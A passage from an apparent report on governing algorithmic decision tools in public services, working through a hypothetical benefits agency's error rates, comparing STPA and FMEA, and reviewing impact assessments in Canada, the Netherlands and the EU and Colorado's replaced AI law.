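| Hit rate rises from 40% to 60% | 120 | 10 | 110 |
| Tool makes half as many errors | 90 | 7 or 8 | about 83 |
| All three | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Each safeguard can correct only what the previous one missed. When caseworkers catch more errors, the panel's corrections fall from 15 to 10, even though the panel works as well as before. An agency that judged the panel by how many decisions it reversed would think the panel had got worse.

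The three changes differ in size and the example doesn't include their costs, so these invented figures don't show that improving the tool is the best use of the agency's money. Halving the errors might take the provider a year, while giving caseworkers the original payslips might take a week.

The calculation also leaves out people whom the tool correctly refused. If caseworkers reached a 60 per cent hit rate only by disputing more readily, they would dispute about 217 correct refusals a month instead of 85.

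Changing one factor may change another. Caseworkers have reason to dispute less often when errors are rarer. If errors were halved, their hit rate would be about 21 per cent, according to the signal detection formula. About 109 wrong refusals would then remain instead of 83, so the agency would lose about a third of the expected gain.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection "defence in depth". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the layers fail independently, the chance that they all miss a problem is the product of their separate miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

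At the agency, every wrong refusal that reaches the panel has already got past a caseworker. If the panel sees the tool's score and the same misleading summary the caseworker saw, it may well make the same mistake. If it reversed 6 of the 18 wrong refusals instead of 15, for example, 174 would remain.

The difference is only nine people because so few appeal. If a campaign tripled the share who appeal, 162 wrong refusals would now remain instead of 135, so the campaign would help 12 people a month instead of 30. To find out whether the panel has this problem, the agency could test it on planted errors that caseworkers have already missed, with and without the tool's score. Randomly chosen errors would make the panel look better than it is, because they would include easy ones that never reach it in practice.

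A second AI model may not provide an independent check either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson earlier found the same pattern in programs that people wrote separately, so replacing the second model with a second person doesn't guarantee independence.

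Safeguards can also depend on the same staff. If the agency moves its second reviewers to manual claims during an outage, disputed refusals will wait or go out unchecked.

### Tracing the links with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding such connections before they cause harm. It covers accidents in which every part works as intended, as well as those in which something breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. This included cars travelling by ferry, which then blocked the ferries until tow trucks came.

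Analysts start with the losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the agency, one loss is that an entitled household goes without money. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The agency's hazards include that an entitled person has been refused and that a claim has waited too long. The agency can control both, but not whether a claimant has savings.

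Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. Caseworkers control which refusals go out, the panel can reverse them, and a manager can stop the tool. All of them act on beliefs that depend on that feedback.

The diagram should show how the tool is used in practice. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They point out that if a hospital requires doctors to use the warnings, the system in effect becomes a controller, although its official role is to support decisions. The agency's organisation chart may put caseworkers above the tool, but if they need permission to disagree with it, the diagram should show that the tool constrains them.

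The analysts then look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the agency | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A caseworker doesn't dispute a refusal based on a misread payslip | Wrong refusal |
| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | A manager stops the tool when staff can process only 100 claims a day | Long wait |
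| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The panel reverses a refusal after the household has lost its home | Wrong refusal |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Staff end manual processing when the supplier first announces a fix, and the tool fails again | Long wait |

Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts leave an unsafe action out of the analysis just because a safeguard exists. The agency therefore cannot leave out the misread payslip just because the claimant can appeal.

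Finally, the analysts work out causal scenarios that explain why someone might take, or fail to take, each action. Suppose the tool counts one employer's wages twice. Caseworkers see a plausible income and confirm the refusals. The panel reverses six of them, but tells only the claimants. The manager sees a normal number of refusals and leaves the tool on.

The lack of feedback from the panel has weakened detection, override and contestability. The agency could require the panel to report the cause of every reversal to the caseworkers and the manager. If staff then found and paid the other 54 people affected by this fault, 111 wrong refusals would remain instead of 165.

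### How it compares with failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part of a system or step of a process could fail. They score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

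A worked example in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* shows how this can hide a link. An AI model that is not robust scores 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 10 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 240. But in the next step, where a clinician interprets the result, faulty AI output scores only 2 for difficulty of detection. There may be a good reason why an error that is almost impossible to notice becomes easy to notice one step later, but the format doesn't require assessors to give it. An agency that filled in such a table could likewise assume, without giving a reason, that its caseworkers would catch the tool's mistakes.

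FMEA can find organisational problems if someone thinks to list them. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* reports 79 new failure modes found by using language models to extend an FMEA of a radiotherapy planning tool. The three with the highest scores all concerned unclear roles or accountability.

FMEA would be a good way for the agency to check each step from the uploaded payslip to the letter. STPA seems better suited to the missing feedback, since the panel did its own job correctly. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the agency would still need its error tests.

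### What happened when researchers tried these methods

The closest real case to the agency is a Dutch city that uses a tool called Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules based on the law. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) drew on eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations for their STPA in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*.

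The city's fundamental rights assessment gave no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count, staff could miss a pattern in the complaints. Poor detection would also make the tool harder to contest, because an outside group would struggle to prove in court that the tool was at fault. Complaints also went to the caseworker responsible for the case, who might repeat her original mistake.

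These scenarios are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that the tool had violated anyone's rights, and no claimants took part. The ombudsmen's staff also thought that mapping the system did little to show how it affected people.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image product. They analysed three stages, from preparation of the training data to use by artists, and spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. In total, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed that a filter for foreign words could also remove new English ones, but only STPA revealed that one team might send its safety requirements to another too late. The same researcher led all six analyses, so ideas from one method could have carried over to the other.

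In a more controlled comparison that did not involve AI, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. On average, STPA found 44 per cent of the safety requirements that the students identified by any method, compared with 33 per cent for FMEA. STPA took 116 minutes and FMEA took 94. Leveson, who developed STPA, and Thomas report that it takes much less time than older methods, but it did not for these beginners.

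In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios in the way clinicians work with diagnostic AI. They built a prototype screen to address these problems but have not yet tested it with clinicians. These studies show that STPA and FMEA can uncover plausible problems, but none measured whether fixing those problems reduced harm.

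### From the findings to a decision

Suppose the agency decided before the tests to accept at most 100 uncorrected wrong refusals a month and to require staff to process at least 200 claims a day by hand in a rehearsal. The official in charge can then choose among four decisions:

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The tool and its safeguards already meet both limits |
| Deploy with conditions | Specific changes would meet the limits, and the agency has tested them |
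| Limit the use | Some uses meet the limits and others don't |
| Do not deploy | No workable version meets the limits, or an alternative without the tool is better |

The agency can't deploy the tool as it stands, because 165 wrong refusals would remain. Raising the hit rate to 60 per cent and tripling the share who appeal would leave 90, which is within the limit. But if the panel still tended to miss the same errors as the caseworkers, 108 would remain. Giving the panel the original documents and hiding the tool's score from it should therefore be a condition of approval.

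If the agency can't make these changes, it could let the tool approve claims but not recommend refusals. Staff would decide the remaining 100 claims a day from the documents, which would use about half of their manual capacity and keep them in practice. They would know that the tool had not approved these claims, so the agency should mix in some that the tool would have approved, which would also test its approvals.

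The agency should do the same calculation for working without the tool. If staff alone would wrongly refuse 150 people a month and appeals corrected the same 8 per cent, about 138 wrongful refusals would remain uncorrected. The tool with its present safeguards would then be worse than no tool, provided that the agency could hire enough people to keep up with claims.

Any approval should also state what happens if later checks find more than 100 uncorrected errors a month. A promise to suspend the tool is credible only while staff can still meet the manual target, so the agency should repeat the rehearsal as well as the error tests. In the Dutch city, the aldermen use the risk assessments to decide whether to approve systems before deployment. They could not apply a limit like the agency's if an assessment had no error count.

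## Whether assessments change what organisations do

Officials in the Dutch city called their tool's errors too "marginal" to count, even though the city had completed a fundamental rights assessment. The claim that impact assessments work can mean four different things: that organisations complete them, that they complete them well, that they change the system as a result, or that fewer people get hurt.

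An official at the benefits agency could fill in an assessment form in an afternoon. A good assessment would report that the tool wrongly recommends 300 refusals a month and that caseworkers catch 40 per cent of them. Giving the appeal panel the original payslips in response would be a change in practice, but it would reduce harm only if fewer than 165 wrong refusals a month then remained uncorrected. The agency would have to repeat its tests to find out.

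There is a fair amount of evidence on the first two claims, a few anecdotes on the third and almost nothing on the fourth.

### Counting assessments

Canada publishes its assessments, so outsiders can count them. In the early days of the Treasury Board's directive there was only one, submitted by the Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. By April 2024 there were 18. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reports that the researcher Joanna Redden released a list of 303 automated tools that month, 95 per cent of them federal. She had spent two years compiling it from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 assessments in August.

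The figures of 18 assessments and 303 systems don't give a compliance rate, because neither is a count of the systems that the directive covers. The Treasury Board replied that many of the 303 tools don't affect individuals or businesses directly. Software that spots marine mammals in aerial photographs, for example, clearly doesn't need an assessment. Some of the other tools were abandoned pilots.

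The federal AI register, launched in November 2025, could have supplied that count. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems may still need an assessment, because they can shape decisions about people outside the institution. The pay assistant at Public Services and Procurement Canada, for instance, was only for the department's own agents. The register's fields, as Das and colleagues describe them, cover a system's users, vendor, data and status, but not whether the department has assessed it. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, had suggested including links to the assessments, noting that departments are supposed to publish them "(and some are)".

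The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to measuring how often organisations assess their systems. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, including experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public algorithm register. These figures are self-reported and now two years old. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) had meanwhile piloted its own fundamental rights assessment. The report on the pilots recommended more sharing between public bodies, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. Sharing would increase the number of completed assessments with little extra work, but an assessment from one municipality would not cover local conditions in another, such as caseworkers' workload.

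American federal agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices, including an impact assessment, to their high-impact AI. How many met the deadline and how many relied on waivers is unclear. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but counts of high-impact systems are hard to compare over time. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the current memorandum with the one it replaced. Both list uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but the newer list leaves out election systems and many uses in education, so an agency could report fewer high-impact systems even if it still uses all of them.

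Under the memorandum, agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, so each system that an agency repaired or retired because of a failed practice would be direct evidence for the third claim. A public list of those systems would be more useful for studying the memorandum's effects than the total number of assessments.

### One published form

A completed impact assessment form can contain very little information. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns employment insurance benefits, which staff recalculate when new information about a claim arrives. They receive about 300,000 of these tasks each year. The department trained a model to predict, for old and inactive claims, whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the "no change" cases and give officers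 the rest.

The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, the lowest. The assessment gives the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, as its answer to six questions. Two of these questions are about the effects on people's rights and freedoms and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The assessment uses another paragraph, which says that officers will be able to focus on more important files, to explain the effects on both people's health and ecosystems.

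The department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, although many people who claim employment insurance have just lost their jobs. Each of the four questions about effects on individuals got the minimum of one point. Data questions contributed 18 of the 30 points. The department also gave some conflicting answers. It reported that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, but earned a mitigation point for saying that the information is used in a closed system with no such connections.

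The form's most important answer describes the worst case, in which the model labels a claim "no change" when the person is owed more. According to the form, the model identifies unchanged claims accurately "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90 per cent of the claims with that label really are unchanged, so closing 100,000 of them would wrongly close about 10,000. It could also mean that the model finds 90 per cent of the unchanged claims, which wouldn't show how many underpaid people it misses. The form doesn't specify which, and the difference matters greatly to people waiting for money.

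The department planned a sensible safeguard: staff would check a random sample of the claims that the model predicted would be unchanged, which nobody would otherwise review. But the sample size is not given on the form. Officers would also recalculate any claim if the client asked about it. At Level I, however, the department has no duty to notify clients about the system, and according to the form the system cannot produce reasons, so an underpaid client might never think to ask. The department received two points for having a recourse process and two for allowing overrides, because the scores depend only on whether these exist. The department consulted nobody outside the federal government.

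This is one form, on an old version of the questionnaire, and others may be much better. In World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials who run the process say that assessments improve when legal and subject specialists join the IT staff. They saw this happen at the immigration department, whose systems account for nearly half of the published assessments. The officials have an interest in reporting progress, but their explanation is plausible, because an economist working alone can describe a model's accuracy without knowing how a late payment affects a claimant.

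### How European organisations assess high-risk systems

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025) draws on 38 interviews held in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with outside experts. The interviews covered AI systems in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public.

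None of the 26 providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk. Some also checked for bias. Respondents were more aware of discrimination than those in the agency's 2020 study, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. They seldom considered the right most directly at stake in their field. No respondent in education mentioned the right to education, and none in public benefits mentioned the right to social security.

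Many assessments were informal. One deployer working in asylum described respect for the rights to asylum and a fair trial as one of the "unspoken premises" of its system. The deployer may have been sincere, but nobody can check this premise because it was never stated.

When organisations did identify a risk, they relied heavily on human oversight. It was usually unclear why they had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. For the benefits agency, a typical entry would be "a caseworker reviews every refusal", although its caseworkers miss 180 of the 300 errors.

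The sample is too small to show how common any of this is across Europe. The duty to assess fundamental rights had not yet taken effect, so these organisations were not breaking it, and several were waiting for a template. The researchers also had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may well have been more careful than those who refused, which would make the results look better than usual practice.

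### From a finding to a change

The same interviews provide some of the few examples of what happens after an assessment. One employer measured its system for bias by age and gender, which increased awareness but "did not lead to the start of new processes, measures or policies". Another employer realised that applicants' addresses could reveal their social class, so it replaced them with the distance to the workplace. However, distance can also depend on which neighbourhoods people can afford, and it is unclear whether a formal assessment prompted the change.

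Completing an impact assessment can at least change how people think. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a study in which 38 university students took on roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing assessments for an imagined AI system. Afterwards, some saw the system's risks differently and thought AI experts had more responsibility for them. The students had no sales target or launch date to meet, so the study is weak evidence of what a company would do.

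An organisation may change a system before it completes the form, because it knows that the questions are coming. Published assessments would not show those changes or the projects that an organisation quietly dropped, so assessments would look less effective than they are. A department can also list a safeguard it had always planned, which makes the assessment seem to have caused it.

Testing the fourth claim would require comparing harm with and without an assessment. Canada had a good opportunity to do this, because departments had until June 2026 to bring their older systems under the directive. Researchers could compare the number of wrong decisions those systems made before and after their first assessments, with newer systems as a control group. They would need error counts from before the assessment, but an organisation that has never assessed its system is unlikely to have them.

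### The main criticisms and the replies

Organisations assess themselves, and an official who wants a project to go ahead has good reason to choose the milder answer. In the EU, self-assessment can even decide whether an assessment is required, because a provider may exempt its system from the high-risk rules by judging that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that people involved with the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification.

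One argument for self-assessment is that outsiders can't do the work alone, because the organisation has the data, the staff and the software. The agency concludes that self-assessment is useful only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. This condition is hard to meet, because some data protection authorities already struggle to carry out their duties.

A deeper criticism is that the organisation that gains from a system usually picks the measures of its impact. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors choose stand-ins for harm that the organisation can understand. The employment insurance form described the effect on people's rights as a reduction in the backlog. An honest, independent assessor who accepted that measure would have reached the same reassuring answer.

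Every assessment needs measures, but some are much closer to the harm than others. The benefits agency could replace "average processing time" with the number of households that miss rent while they wait. Metcalf and colleagues would keep assessments, but they want assessors to define impacts with the people affected and keep them as close as possible to actual harms.

Andrew Selbst (2021), a law professor, predicts in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that companies will empty the exercise of content. Roughly, he argues as follows:

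1. Regulators want companies to consider social effects early, while a design is still easy to change.
2. Only the company knows enough about its system to do this, so the law has to leave it a lot of discretion.
3. Companies use that discretion in line with their existing aims, which include making money and avoiding liability.
4. Staff therefore learn to produce documents that demonstrate compliance, whether or not anyone rethinks the design.

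The repeated paragraph in the Canadian form fits this prediction well, even though a government department wrote it and had no profits to protect.

Selbst nevertheless supports assessments. He thinks they can also help lawmakers learn what organisations are doing, even when organisations don't fully comply. For example, the employment insurance form may have changed nothing in the department, but anyone can read it and see that the accuracy figure is ambiguous and that the questionnaire rewards contradictory answers.

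His later work with Friedler suggests another partial reply. They value the American memoranda because the requirements are specific enough for agencies to follow and overseers to check. An agency can answer "Consider the effect on claimants" with a stock paragraph more easily than "State how many of 370 planted errors your caseworkers caught", although it could still choose errors that are easy to catch.

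The last criticism is that organisations rarely consult the people affected. Canadian departments can skip outside consultation and lose only a few points. Defenders reply that consultation is slow, that the people who turn up may not be typical, and that most claimants can't evaluate a model. The third objection is the weakest, because claimants can explain what happens when a payment is a week late without understanding the model, and an assessor needs that information as much as an evaluation of the model.

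### Publication, outside review and participation

Publication is the cheapest remedy, and it makes it possible to test the other criticisms. But organisations can neglect their duty to publish. Johnson (2026) reports research that found many Australian agencies did not properly comply with a rule requiring them to publish statements about their use of AI. A published description may also leave out what matters. Das and colleagues found that Canada's register has plenty of information about what systems can do but obscures the training and judgment that staff need to run them, a result they call "visibility without contestability".

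In the EU, deployers will have to publish a summary of their fundamental rights assessment in a public database, unless the system is used for policing, migration, asylum or border control. Some of those uses must stay partly confidential, but publishing the number of errors found in a test would rarely help a criminal, and the people affected by these systems can lose their liberty or their right to stay in the country.

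Outside review is stronger because a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind an answer. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents. But Canada requires a review only from Level II upwards, and the department's own answers determine the level. The employment insurance system was in Level I, so it did not need an outside reviewer, who could have asked what "90%" meant. The Treasury Board could address this by sending a random sample of Level I forms to reviewers.

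A reviewer can also miss the same harms as the organisation it reviews. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, and the National Research Council reviewed it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's assessment and the Council's review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and limited impacts, while applicants were trying to work out from one another's cases how decisions were made. Waiting was a large part of what applicants suffered, and the documents did not adequately capture that harm. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, and they may blame the system for delays that have other causes. Even so, reading a few dozen posts would have shown an assessor the need to ask about waiting.

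Requiring participation addresses this gap most directly. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) want the EU's fundamental rights assessments to require it. One attempt at participation took place in San José, California, where a pilot used cameras and image recognition to find potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how researchers worked with the city's privacy office on a process for community groups to respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

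Participation matters most when claimants can influence the system's scope. Claimants invited to a meeting after the benefits agency had signed the contract could improve the refusal letter but not stop the tool from recommending refusals. The agency should consult them before it chooses a system, pay them for their time and publish its response to each objection. It would still need to test for errors, because claimants don't know how many wrong refusals caseworkers have confirmed.

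If the agency could adopt only one of these remedies, outside review of its error tests would probably help the most, provided the reviewer published the results.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law would have made deployers of high-risk systems assess the systems' impact at least once a year, and again after a substantial change, mainly to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments. Businesses objected, legislators postponed the law, and xAI sued to block it.

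On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Colorado AI Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the changes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Notice before use | Required | Required |
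| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required, but not for predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits, but exempts some uses, including some fraud prevention. In May, xAI signalled that it would seek an injunction, which could delay the law's start.

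The standard for human review is concrete. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and look at the relevant primary evidence available. She may not simply defer to the tool. Under this standard, a benefits reviewer would have to look at the payslip, which is what the claimant with the misread wage needs.

Enforcement is weaker. People can't sue under the new law, so they depend on the state attorney general, who must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The phrase "commercially reasonable" also lets deployers argue that individual reviews cost too much. That argument might be strongest for a company that has made thousands of wrong decisions, because it would have so many to review.

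### Checking beforehand or correcting afterwards

Colorado repealed the first law without ever enforcing it, so the repeal is not evidence that impact assessments fail. It does force a choice between two ways of protecting people, and there are good arguments for both.

The case for assessing a system before it is used is that some harms can't be undone later, such as an eviction, and others won't be reported, such as discrimination that no single applicant can see. When a system goes down, there is no individual decision to challenge. A law that relies on challenges also fails to protect people who don't make one. Organisations can change a system more cheaply before they have signed a contract and retrained their staff.

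One argument for correcting mistakes afterwards is that assessors can foresee little. Nobody at the benefits agency predicted that the tool would misread one employer's new payslips, but a claimant holding the payslip can find the mistake in a minute. She also wants the right answer, whereas the agency may prefer a reassuring one. Another argument is that the burden falls mostly on deployers whose decisions people dispute, so a company with a harmless tool doesn't have to write a long document about it. A third is that a successful challenge gives the person a definite result, while an assessment may be filed and ignored.

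The choice between better notices and an assessment also depends on how often organisations act on what assessments find. Suppose that better notices at the benefits agency would triple the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, preventing 30 uncorrected refusals a month. Suppose also that an assessment would raise the caseworkers' hit rate to 60 per cent if the agency acted on it, preventing 55 a month. If agencies acted on such assessments less than about 55 per cent of the time, the notices would help more people on average.

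Nobody has measured how often organisations act on their assessments, but the employer that learned its system was biased and did nothing is a discouraging example. Colorado's legislators therefore had a reasonable case for keeping the individual rights if they were going to keep only one part, though a much weaker one for dropping every check beforehand. A short error test, with a limit the deployer sets in advance, would have cost far less than the original programme and would have covered people who never ask for a review.

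The new law requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. If those records include the result of each human review, the attorney general could see how often reviewers change decisions, and could ask a deployer with many reversals what it did about the decisions that were never reviewed.
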